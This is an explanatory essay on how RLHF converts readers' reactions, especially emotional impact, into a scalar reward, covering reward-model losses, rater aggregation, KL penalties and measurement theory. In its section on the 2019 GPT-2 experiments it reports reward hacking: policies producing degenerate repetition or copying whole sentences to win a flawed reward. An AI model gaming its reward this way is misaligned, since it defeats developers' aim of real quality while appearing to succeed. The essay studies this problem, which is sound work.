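# Turning readers' reactions to text into a numerical reward

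## How a reader's reaction becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgments of what it writes. Developers use it when a task has no right answer that a program could check. Software can verify a sum or run a piece of code. But the machine-learning researcher Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his online course on RLHF that no comparable check exists for deciding which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.

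Training, however, requires numbers, and people's reactions are not numerical. A *reaction* is whatever a person feels, thinks or does because of reading a text. The feelings, whatever their kind or direction, are the text's *emotional impact*. Somebody has to decide how to convert a feeling, such as a lump in the throat, into a score, such as 74, and what to do when another reader feels little.

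### From reading to reward

A reader's reaction to a text depends on who reads it and when. If a model writes a eulogy for a retired bus driver, a stranger who is paid per eulogy and has forty more to read will not read it as the driver's daughter would. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction to the field, lists instructions, cultural context and time pressure among the conditions under which people make such judgments, and adds that two reasonable people may disagree.

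The reader then feels something, though the feeling may have little to do with the writing. For example, a person who buried a parent last month may cry at almost any eulogy.

A reader who then records a reaction as a score or a choice is also a *rater*. A *rating* is a number or ordered category for one text, such as 70 out of 100 or four stars, and a *comparison* is a choice between two or more texts. Lambert shows three forms: a thumbs up or down, a choice between two answers side by side, and an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, from early work on Anthropic's Claude models. Anything the form does not ask about is missing from every later step, so a rater who found the eulogy comforting and a rater who found it unbearable can both enter 70.

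Usually several people rate the same text, and a rule called the *aggregation* combines their ratings into one value. A careless rule can produce a value that doesn't reflect any rater's judgment.

People are too slow to score every text that training produces, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the pooled judgment for unrated texts. Its output is the *scalar reward*, the single number that training is meant to increase. A reward model can learn to favor a feature that merely accompanied high scores in its data, such as a mention of grandchildren, and give high scores to eulogies that include it but move no one.

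Finally, the *policy* (the language model being trained) writes new eulogies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring texts more likely. The algorithm has no way to distinguish deserved high scores from mistaken ones, so it also makes texts that the reward model overrates more likely. When the measured reward rises but the quality that developers wanted to measure does not, this is usually called *reward hacking*.

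### Two ways to train a reward model

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small final layer to an existing language model, so that it outputs one number for a whole text. They then train the model to reduce a *loss*, a measure of how wrong its current output is.

With ratings, the usual loss is the squared error:

loss = (r(text) − rating)²

where r(text) is the reward model's output. If a rater gave 90 and the model predicts 70, the loss is 20² = 400; a miss of 10 costs only 100. This loss also does some aggregating of its own. If three raters give one text three different ratings and the developer feeds in all three, the prediction with the smallest total squared error is their average.

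With comparisons there is no target number, only a text that the rater chose and a text that the rater rejected. The standard way to get scores out of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives the loss from it step by step. Give every text a positive strength p, and assume that a judge picks text i over text j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). A text of strength 3 then beats a text of strength 1 three times out of four. A neural network produces numbers of any sign, so write each strength as e^r, where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) leaves

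P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j).

The symbol σ stands for the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which squeezes any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A score gap of 0 gives 0.5, a coin toss. A gap of 2 gives about 0.88, and a gap of −2 about 0.12. Training looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

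loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen text 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when it scores them equally, and 2.13 when it scores the chosen text 2 points lower.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A reward of 5 means that a eulogy outscores one with a reward of 3, not that it is moving in any absolute sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. Developers use the model because its loss is simple. The text also notes that the model does not imply that human values literally form a single scale.

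It was unclear for some time which loss works better, because people had collected ratings and comparisons on different texts. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for the same pairs of answers. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, then said which of the two was better and by how much. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, raters still consistently preferred one answer.

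The team then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. The model trained with squared error on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. The plain Bradley–Terry loss gave 91.5, and a version that multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the raters' preference (1, 2 or 3) gave 92.7. Training on ratings first and then on strength-weighted comparisons gave 93.7. The gaps are small and come from a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning, so they are weak evidence of which loss would better capture how a eulogy affects people.

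The same work describes in unusual detail how the team pooled raters' judgments. Three to five raters judged most pairs on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. For each pair, the team kept the three most similar judgments, averaged them and rounded the result. They discarded the 10% of pairs where those three judgments differed by more than two points. They also left out of training the pairs that rounded to zero, which were 22% of the samples. If two raters slightly prefer the first answer (−1 each) and one slightly prefers the second (1), the average is −0.33, which rounds to zero. The pair is then left out even though two of the three raters preferred the first answer.

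Agreement between raters, on a measure where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878 over these steps. Much of that rise comes from discarding pairs on which raters disagreed. Such disagreement is arguably mostly noise when raters judge helpfulness, but when they judge emotional impact, the discarded pairs may well be the ones where readers felt different things.

### The penalty for moving away

A reward model is trained on a limited range of texts, typically ones that the original language model wrote. Its scores for very different texts are unreliable, and some will be far too high. Developers therefore subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

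Each time the policy writes a text, the training program computes how probable that text was under the policy and under the model that the policy started as. The more probable the text has become, the larger the penalty the program subtracts from the reward. A coefficient, β, scales this penalty. With β at 0.1, a eulogy that has become eight times as likely as it was at the start loses about 0.2 points of reward (0.1 times the natural logarithm of 8). Raising β keeps the policy closer to its starting point and reduces the reward model's influence.

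### The 2019 experiments

Much of the current method comes from OpenAI's work on GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave a 774-million-parameter version short excerpts from books and had it write the next 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). Raters from the labelling company Scale AI saw each excerpt with four possible continuations. In one task they picked the most positive and happy continuation, and in the other the most vividly descriptive. The team offered four options to get more judgments from the time each rater spent reading the excerpt. The loss extended the Bradley–Terry loss to four options, with the probability of each option equal to its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four.

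About 5,000 such choices were enough for each task, and quadrupling that number brought no clear gain. The reward model trained on these choices then guided training on two million continuations. In the final test, three raters judged each of 1,024 excerpts, and by majority vote they preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. The team also trained a policy using an automatic classifier of positive and negative Amazon reviews. Raters preferred the policy trained on human choices 77% of the time, so those choices conveyed something about happy prose that the classifier did not.

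The judges behind the 86% figure came from the same pool of raters as the training data, as OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) also states, and Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous". The figure therefore shows only that the policy learned what these raters pick. The raters also did not agree much with one another. Two of them chose the same sentiment continuation out of four 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, while two of the paper's authors agreed 62% of the time.

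The ratings are also a limited measure of emotional impact. The instructions told raters to consider the moods of the characters, the narrator and the events, but didn't ask how the raters themselves felt, so a rater could correctly pick the happiest continuation and be bored by it.

The project first used ratings from 1 to 10 but later dropped them. Two good raters would put texts in roughly the same order but spread their scores differently across the scale, so the team had to rescale the scores before pooling them. Scores also drifted during training as raters got used to the policy's changing output.

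Without a KL penalty, a policy trained with the Amazon classifier as its reward produced strings such as "easily easily easily!". In a separate task, summarising news articles, the team collected 60,000 choices and got a policy that copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but the researchers did not. OpenAI suspected that raters in a hurry had taken a shortcut by selecting summaries that copied. The reward model learned the same preference and trained the policy to copy.

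On another occasion, a bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty overnight. The instructions had told raters to rate sexually explicit text very low, so by morning the policy was writing only sexually explicit text, still in fluent English.

### What has changed since

The outline remains the same, and most of the changes concern how developers collect the judgments and what kind of model predicts them. According to Lambert, almost everyone now trains on pairs, one chosen text and one rejected, and keeps ratings as supplementary data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a typical reward model. Its developers started with a language model of 72 billion parameters, roughly ninety times the size of the 2019 GPT-2, and trained it in a single pass over the human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. They treat its score as a proxy for quality.

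A choice between two texts doesn't record how strongly the rater preferred one, so several teams have tried to add that information to training. For its open model Llama 2, Meta required a strongly preferred text to outscore the other by a wider margin. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because its benefit diminished at scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) still uses Wang and colleagues' loss, which weights each comparison by the strength of the preference.

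The same project also trained *generative* reward models, which write a critique of a text before giving it a numerical score. A first attempt that started from an ordinary chat model failed, and the team concluded that the approach needs a starting model that reasons before it responds. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists feedback from other AI models and automatic checks of the answer as alternatives to human judgments.

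### Three readers and three eulogies

The question of how to handle readers who feel differently about the same text remains. In an invented example, three people each read three eulogies, A, B and C, and answer "How much did this move you?" for each one on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Eulogy A | Eulogy B | Eulogy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 90 | 30 | 36 |
| Reader 2 | 50 | 60 | 51 |
| Reader 3 | 60 | 68 | 70 |

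Each reader has a different favourite. Eulogy A has the highest score in the table, yet Readers 2 and 3 both put it last. Reader 1's scores span 60 points, while those of Readers 2 and 3 span only 10 points each. A may have shaken Reader 1 more than any eulogy shook the others, or Reader 1 may just tend to use bigger numbers. Reader 2 scores A and C one point apart, which might be a faint preference or a slip of the hand.

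A developer who wants to train on these nine numbers needs one value for each of the three eulogies, and has to decide which eulogy should get the highest reward.

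## Can one number describe how a text affects a reader?

Reader 1 gave Eulogy A 90 out of 100 for how much it moved them. That 90 may reflect grief, admiration for the dead man, or the enjoyment some people take in a good cry. Before combining Reader 1's score with anyone else's, we should ask how much of one person's reaction a single number can describe.

### Categories, dimensions and appraisals

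Psychologists don't agree on a theory of emotion, as *The Ambiguous World of Emotion Representation* (Sethu, Mower Provost and colleagues, 2019) points out to engineers who build emotion-recognition systems. Researchers who label emotion in text mostly borrow from three traditions.

One tradition sorts feelings into categories. Paul Ekman's 1992 article *An argument for basic emotions* is the usual source for a list of six: joy, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Robert Plutchik had already arranged eight emotions on a wheel in 1980. Such lists match how people talk, but they suit some texts badly. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), a paper on emotions in news headlines, mentions a team that labelled poetry and wanted to add aesthetic emotions, the feelings people have in response to art, to the usual list.

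Another tradition describes feelings by their position on a few dimensions. James Russell's 1980 circumplex model uses two, valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, while depression is unpleasant and low in arousal. Anger and fear have nearly the same position because both are unpleasant and high in arousal. Albert Mehrabian and Russell added a third dimension, dominance, which separates anger from fear. As *Emotion-Aware Design* (2025) explains, anger goes with a high degree of control and fear with a sense of powerlessness.

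Appraisal theories, developed by Richard Lazarus and Klaus Scherer among others, explain a feeling by the evaluation that produces it. In Scherer's version, a person checks whether an event is new, whether it matters to their goals and whether they can cope with it. These checks explain why a bus driver's daughter and a paid stranger react differently to the driver's eulogy, since only the daughter's life is affected by the loss.

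Han and Adolphs (2024), in *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life*, asked more than 1,000 people to rate their feelings about some 150 short narratives on 28 scales, such as "afraid", "happy" and "fairness". They dropped five unreliable scales and looked for a few factors underlying the rest. Valence accounted for 48% of the variation that the scales shared, arousal for 21%, and a third factor, which they call generalizability, for 13%. Using two factors instead of one clearly improved the fit, but further factors helped only a little. The experiences formed no clear clusters, even for the basic emotions, which counts against treating emotion categories as naturally separate.

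The largest part of what readers reported runs along one line, from unpleasant to pleasant (valence), and a single number could capture that part. But "How much did this move you?" doesn't measure where a reader is on that line. *Being moved by modern abstract art* describes being moved as a mostly positive blend of sadness and joy, often with middling or low arousal. A high score on this question therefore doesn't determine the reader's valence or arousal.

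Even three numbers don't fully capture how a text affects a reader. Buechel and Hahn (2022), in *EmoBank*, had crowdworkers rate about 10,000 English sentences for valence, arousal and dominance. For the news headlines among them, they used these ratings alone to predict other people's ratings of how strongly each headline expressed the six basic emotions. The predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.78 for joy but only 0.17 for surprise. Human raters also agree poorly about surprise (0.36), so the low correlation is probably due in part to noise in the ratings.

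Appraisals are harder to collect. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) asked 1,101 people for their social media posts and had them rate the event behind each post on 21 appraisals. Other people then read 1,440 of the posts and guessed how the writers had rated the events. Their guesses came no closer than a baseline that always gives the average, so a developer who wants appraisals would have to ask the person who had the reaction.

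### What a "how moving?" score can mix

A reader who answers "How much did this move you?" may be reporting how intense the feeling was, how much they liked the text, whether they approve of it, or how much good it did them. These often rise together, so it is easy to miss the cases where they don't. A eulogy that dwells on a man's last hours in hospital could move his daughter strongly, yet she might dislike it, think it improper and sleep worse for a week.

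Merging two such judgments loses little information when they nearly coincide. In *Affinity for Poetry and Aesthetic Appreciation of Joyful and Sad Poems*, Kraxenberger and Menninghaus (2017) asked readers how beautifully each poem was written and how much they liked it. The answers went together so closely (a consistency of 0.9, where 1 is perfect) that the researchers averaged them. They warn that this would not work everywhere, since horror fans like the films without reporting much beauty.

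Intensity is less consistently related to liking. Horror fans seem to like horror films because of the arousal and suspense, but *Measuring aesthetic emotions*, which presents a questionnaire for feelings about art, cites studies in which fear and distress were associated with lower liking. A developer therefore can't tell from the strength of a reaction alone whether the reader liked the text.

A reader's rating of how moving a text is can also reflect approval of what the text describes. According to *The Pleasure Evoked by Sad Music*, moving events often fit people's ideals and their norms about how to treat others. So a eulogy for a driver who always waited for late passengers may score higher than a better-written one that mentions his drinking, because the first makes the rater approve of him more.

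Zhou, Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Sadness and being moved after tragic narrative exposure show opposing associations*, assigned 164 adults to read *The Little Match Girl*, watch an animation of it, or watch a documentary about how factories make matches. Before and after, participants rated how sad and how moved they felt, and how well they thought they could cope with difficulties at that moment. Sadder participants rated their ability to cope lower (standardised coefficient −0.447), while more deeply moved participants rated it higher (0.202).

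This is thin evidence about benefit. The link with being moved was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for general positive and negative feelings, the three groups did not differ in how well they felt able to cope, and all the data are self-reports from one short session. It is still a reason not to combine sadness and being moved into one "impact" score and assume that a higher score is better for the reader.

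### Felt emotion and recognised emotion

A reader can see that a eulogy is sad without feeling sad. Buechel and Hahn give the example of a headline reporting that Italy has beaten France in a World Cup final. The journalist may feel nothing while writing it, but readers in the two countries react strongly. Buechel and Hahn asked their crowdworkers to estimate what an average reader would feel, because this made it easier to exclude careless workers. An average reader's reaction to that headline would probably not match how readers felt in either Italy or France.

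The emotions a reader recognises in a text may belong to different people. A eulogy for a driver may describe his contentment and his widow's grief in a single sentence. *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction* (2022) reports that a model which predicts emotions separately for each person in a described event does much better than models that assign emotions to the text as a whole. Raters in the 2019 GPT-2 experiments had to make one choice that covered several such perspectives.

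Most of the evidence on how much felt and recognised emotion differ comes from music. Schubert (2013), in *Emotion felt by the listener and expressed by the music*, compiled 16 comparisons from a decade of research. Listeners often rated the emotion they felt as equal to or weaker than the emotion they heard in the music, and the gap was smaller for music they liked or had chosen themselves. But in the experiment reported in *Sad music induces pleasant emotion*, listeners felt more romantic and more cheerful than the sad pieces sounded to them, though less tragic.

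Researchers have often measured only the emotion that people recognise in a work, and not the emotion they feel. *The Emotion-to-Music Mapping Atlas (EMMA)* reports that 75% of the relevant music studies did this. Text may behave differently from music, but a paid rater who has already read dozens of eulogies that day also seems likely to recognise more sadness than they feel. *Beyond the words*, a study of how people judge poems, asked readers specifically for the emotions they felt. The wording matters, because the same rater could answer 80 to "How sad is this?" and 20 to "How sad did this make you?"

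### Sad texts, mixed feelings and feelings that change

If valence were the reward, sad texts would score lower than joyful ones, even when readers like them as much or more. In Kraxenberger and Menninghaus's study, 128 people each read six poems from a set of 24 sad and 24 joyful German poems. Their combined ratings for beauty and liking, on a seven-point scale, averaged 4.70 for the sad poems and 4.36 for the joyful ones. The difference is small compared with the spread of the ratings, and the researchers suggest that readers may simply be more used to sad poems.

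*The Pleasure Evoked by Sad Music* describes a study of 38 film clips in which people who felt sadder also enjoyed the clip more. Once the researchers took into account how moved people were, sadness had no further link with enjoyment. Sadness therefore appears to contribute to a state that viewers value, rather than being something they put up with for the sake of something else in the film.

A single number also can't show that a reader has mixed feelings. Suppose a reader's grief at a eulogy scores −5 and their warmth towards the dead man scores +4. The net valence is −1, the same as for a reader whom the eulogy slightly annoyed. Adding arousal as a second number doesn't fix this, because a single point on the two dimensions can represent only one emotion at a time (*Dimensional Distribution Emotion State*, 2026). Some psychologists therefore collect separate ratings of positive and negative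 feeling.

Öhman and Mohammad (2026), in *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, measured how often reducing emotion labels to one polarity gives the wrong valence. They used tweets that some annotators had labeled with emotions such as joy or anger and others had judged for overall valence. On tweets with a clear overall valence, a simple table that counts each emotion as positive or negative got only 3.5% of its predictions wrong. A model that averaged the typical valence of each label was wrong on 33.6% of the tweets with both positive and negative labels, and on 2.7% of the others. The mixed tweets made up 9.0% of the tweets with a clear valence but 54.8% of the model's errors.

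One signed number is a good summary of how most tweets affect a reader. But eulogies are much more likely than the average tweet to evoke grief and affection at once.

A reader's feelings also change during a text. Suppose the intensity of someone's feelings over the four paragraphs of one eulogy is 2, 9, 4, 1, and over another is 3, 4, 5, 6. The first has a higher peak (9 against 6), but the second has a higher average (4.5 against 4) and a stronger ending (6 against 1). A rater who gives one score at the end has to choose between these summaries, usually without being told which to use.

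Researchers can ask for ratings more often. *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* uses one dataset in which people rated how they felt at every half-second of a video, and another with ratings from before a conversation, after it, and in retrospect. But frequent ratings introduce errors of their own. Sethu and colleagues report that people who rate continuously can lag more than three seconds behind what they are reacting to.

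A score given right after reading can't include delayed effects, such as a line that comes back to the reader a month later. Kraxenberger and Menninghaus had their readers read every poem twice because earlier work suggested that literary language takes effect gradually. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to build later effects into the reward in *EmoLLM*. Their dialogue model predicted how a reply would change a user's needs, appraisals and emotions, if necessary several steps ahead, and another model judged whether the prediction was plausible. They limited the number of steps because errors accumulate with each one. The users in this training were simulated, so there were no real delayed reactions to check the predictions against.

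### A eulogy against a joke

A developer might respond to all this by asking for two numbers, a valence from −5 to 5 and an intensity from 0 to 10. Say that one reader gives a eulogy −1 and 9, and a joke +3 and 4. Training still needs a single reward, so the developer combines them:

score = w × valence + intensity

With w = 1, the eulogy scores 8 and the joke 7. With w = 2, the eulogy scores 7 and the joke 10. The ranking flips at w = 1.25, where both texts score 7.75.

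The reader never stated w, so even if both of their answers are accurate, the ranking depends on a weight that somebody else chose, perhaps without noticing, since simply adding the two columns means choosing w = 1. Asking about liking and benefit as well only adds more weights to choose. Zhang and colleagues make detailed predictions, but they also end with a weighted combination of scores.

The alternative is to ask the reader which of the two texts affected them more, so that the reader does the weighing and nobody has to write a formula. The best argument for a single number relies on these answers.

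### The argument that a number exists

The argument needs three premises about one reader and a finite set of texts.

1. *Completeness.* For any two texts, the reader can tell which affected them more, or that both affected them equally.
2. *No cycles.* If one text affected the reader at least as much as another, and that one at least as much as a third, then the first affected them at least as much as the third.
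3. *Stability.* The reader would give the same answers if asked again.

Stability ensures that there is one order to represent. The other two premises then guarantee that every text can be given a number, with a higher number always meaning a greater effect. Course notes from Columbia University's *Choice, Preferences and Utility* state the general theorem that numbers can reproduce a preference order on a finite set if and only if the order is complete and free of cycles.

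A text's number can be the count of texts in the set, including itself, that it equals or exceeds in effect. For Reader 2, who put Eulogy B above C and C above A, this gives 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for A. These numbers always match the reader's ordering. If a text x affected the reader at least as much as a text y, then x equals or exceeds everything that y does, because there are no cycles, so x's number is at least as high. If x affected the reader more than y, x's number is strictly higher, because its count also includes x itself, which y's count does not.

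Reader 2's original scores of 60, 51 and 50 give the same order. The next section discusses whether the gaps between such scores mean anything.

The condition that the set be finite is hardly a limitation here, because there are only finitely many texts of any given length. It excludes cases such as a reader who would not accept the slightest loss of sincerity for any gain in polish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* cites a proof by the economist Debreu that no standard utility function can represent such preferences, but that proof concerns quantities that vary continuously. The premises are easier to doubt than the finiteness condition.

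### Texts that a reader cannot rank

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) uses the example of choosing between a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Its small-improvement argument also applies to the effects of a eulogy and a joke. Suppose a reader thinks about both and doesn't find either more affecting. If the effects were equal, a slightly better punchline that made the joke a little more affecting than before would make it more affecting than the eulogy. But the reader may well still not find it more affecting, in which case the two effects were not equal to begin with.

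Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation, which she calls being *on a par*. She writes about value rather than emotional impact, but her argument applies to any two items that differ in several respects, as the effects of a eulogy and a joke do.

Other philosophers accept the example but explain it differently. Perhaps one text did affect the reader more, but the reader can't tell which. Perhaps "affected more" is too vague for the question to have an answer, or the two effects can't be compared at all. Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone doesn't rule out vagueness.

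Her chaining argument is meant to show that such items are still comparable. It starts with a joke so feeble that the eulogy clearly affected the reader more, then improves the joke in tiny steps, each in only one respect. If no tiny step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, the finished joke must still be comparable with the eulogy. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that the argument probably has the same flaw as the old puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap. Boot rejects outright the principle that a tiny step can't make a comparable pair incomparable.

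This dispute matters less to a developer than it might seem. If the texts are on a par or incomparable, the order has a gap, so by the theorem no numbers can reproduce it. If the comparison is vague, there is no definite order to reproduce. A correct number is sure to exist only if the reader just doesn't know how the texts compare, and in that case the reader can't report it.

Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges, like single numbers, can't represent parity, and gives a mathematical proof. If Chang is right, giving each text a range, such as 60 to 75, instead of a single number wouldn't solve the problem.

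Rating forms tend to hide cases where a rater cannot rank two answers. HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, has no option for a tie, so the rater must favor one answer anyway, and the data look complete.

### Cycles within one reader

A single reader who judges texts by several criteria can also have circular preferences. Suppose a reader scores three texts as follows and, from any pair, picks the one that scores higher on two of the three criteria.

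| | Intensity | Liking | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eulogy | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Letter | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Joke | 4 | 8 | 5 |

Suppose a reader compares texts on intensity, liking and benefit, and chooses whichever is ahead on two of the three. The eulogy beats the letter on intensity and liking, the letter beats the joke on intensity and benefit, and the joke beats the eulogy on liking and benefit. Giving each text a single number can't reproduce these choices, because the eulogy would need a higher number than the letter, the letter a higher number than the joke, and the joke a higher number than the eulogy.

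A reader who added up the criteria with fixed weights could never end up here. The example therefore proves only that a sensible-looking rule can produce cycles, and leaves open how many readers follow such a rule. (Votes among several readers can produce cycles too, which a later section covers.)

The traditional argument against cyclic preferences, the money pump, gives raters no reason to make their preferences consistent. In the money pump, which teaching notes from Simon Fraser University set as an exercise, someone who will pay a dollar for every swap to an option they prefer can go round the cycle forever, losing money each time. Raters trade nothing, so they lose no money, and they may see the three pairs days apart.

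Suppose a reward model is trained only on three choices that form a cycle, with text A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. Each text has one win and one loss, so the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices best by giving all three texts the same score. These equal scores make definite preferences indistinguishable from indifference.

### The same reader on another day

In a second study, Öhman and Mohammad asked students to judge a word on its own as positive, negative, both or neither, and later to judge the same word inside a sentence. Their judgment changed in 56.8% of 1,617 pairs. For a few control words, the researchers had written sentences meant to leave the reading unchanged, but the judgment still changed in 19.9% of pairs.

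The study involved only 29 students and four control words. Reactions to whole texts may well be more stable, because a eulogy supplies much of its own context. But readers also bring context, such as whatever they read just before or a funeral last month. Ambivalent judgments were the least stable. Of the words students had called both positive and negative, only 13.9% kept that label in a sentence, and most of the others were relabeled positive or negative in nearly equal numbers. If texts behave similarly, a reader with mixed feelings about a eulogy could call it positive or negative depending on the day.

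The Bradley–Terry model allows for some inconsistency. If a reader picks the eulogy over the joke 60% of the time, the model scores the eulogy about 0.41 points higher and treats the other 40% of choices as chance. But suppose the reader always picks the eulogy in the evening and the joke in the morning, and makes 60% of the comparisons in the evening. The gap is still 0.41, although it describes neither of the reader's two consistent preferences. A developer could record the time and the reader's mood and fit separate scores for different times and moods, but each score would then describe the reader only under those conditions.

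### Representing the answer instead of the feeling

A defender of the single number can reply that it records a reader's answer and need not describe a feeling. Reader 1 answered 90 to "How much did this move you?", and on this view a reward model succeeds if it predicts such answers well. Economics came to treat utility in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists in the 1930s wanted to free their field from the idea that utility measures pleasure. The later theory takes preferences as basic and constructs the numbers to reflect them.

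This reply is fair, but it makes the wording of the question part of the measurement. If the form had asked how much Eulogy A would move an average reader, Reader 1 might have written 55, and that would have been just as correct. A policy that earns more reward has, at best, learned to write texts that get higher answers. Showing that readers also feel more, like the texts more or benefit from them requires separate evidence. The premises also remain in doubt under this reply, because answers, like feelings, can be cyclic or change from day to day.

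How well one number can describe a reader's reaction depends on the question. "Would you want to read this again?" leaves the reader little to weigh, so a number based on the answers has a fairly clear meaning. "How much did this affect you?" requires readers to decide for themselves how a strong unpleasant feeling compares with a mild pleasant one. Two readers who decide differently can have the same feelings about a eulogy and still give different numbers.

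## What a rating says: order, distance and comparison

Reader 2 gave Eulogy B 60 points, C 51 and A 50. B's lead over C is nine times C's lead over A, but that ratio reflects how Reader 2 felt only if equal gaps on the reader's scale stand for equal differences in feeling.

### Order and distance

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how much the numbers can be changed without losing the information in them. On an *ordinal scale*, only the order has meaning, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. His example is the hardness of minerals. On an *interval scale*, equal gaps between numbers also mean equal differences in the thing measured. For example, a gap of ten degrees Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the thermometer. To keep gaps comparable, one can only multiply every number by a positive constant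 and add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Averages need an interval scale. Suppose two raters score a poem and a letter from 1 to 5.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Mean | Mean if a 5 counts as 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Letter | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The letter has the higher mean. But the step from 4 to 5 may be worth more than the other steps, for instance because the form stops at 5 and even a rater moved to tears can't choose anything higher. If a 5 should count as 8, the poem has the higher mean, as it does for any value above 6. Counting the top rating as 5 or as 8 keeps the categories in the same order, so both scorings are equally good as ordinal records.

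This can't happen on an interval scale, because multiplying every rating by a positive constant and adding another constant changes every mean in the same way, so the order of the means stays the same.

Some comparisons of means are reliable even on an ordinal scale. If the poem had received 3 and 5 and the letter 2 and 4, the poem's low score and high score would each exceed the letter's, so the poem would keep the higher mean under any rescaling that preserved the order of the scores. The order of the means can flip only when one text has both the lower low score and the higher high score, as one would expect of a text that moves some people deeply and leaves others cold.

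This classification leads to a rule, summed up in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), that researchers should use only statistics that come out the same under every legitimate choice of numbers. The median qualifies, because the same rater stays in the middle under all of them. But it ignores how strongly the other raters reacted, so ratings of 1, 4 and 5 have the same median as three 4s.

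A reward model trained with squared error treats ratings as interval data, since predicting 4 for a text rated 5 gives the same error as predicting 1 for a text rated 2. Using a single rater doesn't avoid the problem, because training the policy raises the average reward over all the texts it might write. A policy whose texts get 2 half the time and 5 the other half therefore ranks below one whose texts always get 4. That ranking is wrong if the difference in quality between 4 and 5 is larger than the difference between 2 and 4.

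### The dispute over averaging

Stevens wrote that, strictly speaking, means should not be used with an ordinal scale, but that they have "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because they often lead to useful results. He added that such means are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), an article about statistics in research on human-computer interaction, says the wider debate has gone on for nearly a century.

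Some statisticians reject the classification as a guide to practice. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people who rely on it ignore critics' original objections and decades of progress in data analysis. Others argue that averaging the answers to several related questions gives something close to an interval scale. This argument helps little here, because "How much did this move you?" is a single question.

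Defenders of averaging can also cite studies, going back to the 1930s, in which common tests such as the t test worked well on data that broke their assumptions. Fayers (2011) points out in *Alphas, betas and skewy distributions* that this robustness is mainly protection against false alarms. Analysts who ignore the shape of their data can still miss many real differences. A developer also needs a value for each text rather than a test of whether two texts differ, and an error in that value goes straight into the reward.

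Averages can also put two items in the wrong order, which is more worrying. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, recommend *ordered-probit* models instead. These models assume that feelings about an item follow a bell curve on a continuous scale, which cut-off points divide into the categories on the form. The cut-offs are estimated from the data, so the categories need not be equally wide. In one of the paper's examples, a model that treated the ratings of two films as quantities put one film clearly ahead, but the ordered-probit model put the other clearly ahead and fitted the ratings much better.

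The ordered-probit model also relies on an assumption, because nobody observes the bell curve it uses. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), which deals with surveys on topics such as wellbeing and trust, describes earlier work showing that virtually any finding from such ratings can be reversed by changing the scale in some way that keeps the answers in the same order. Researchers need strong assumptions about how feelings vary within each category, and how people turn feelings into answers, even to know which of two groups is higher on average. Many of those changes of scale may be far-fetched, but researchers can't rule them out from the ratings alone.

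### The case for comparing

A developer could also ask readers for comparisons or rankings instead of numbers. In *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions*, Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso (2021) argue that people should label emotion this way, and that models should learn from the resulting order.

Part of their argument draws on adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in full in 1964. According to this theory, people experience anything new relative to a baseline, which is a weighted average of what they have experienced before. A rater would then judge a tenth eulogy against the previous nine, so a 60 early in a session might not mean the same as a 60 at the end. If raters compare anyway, it is better to show them what to compare with than to let each use an unknown, shifting baseline.

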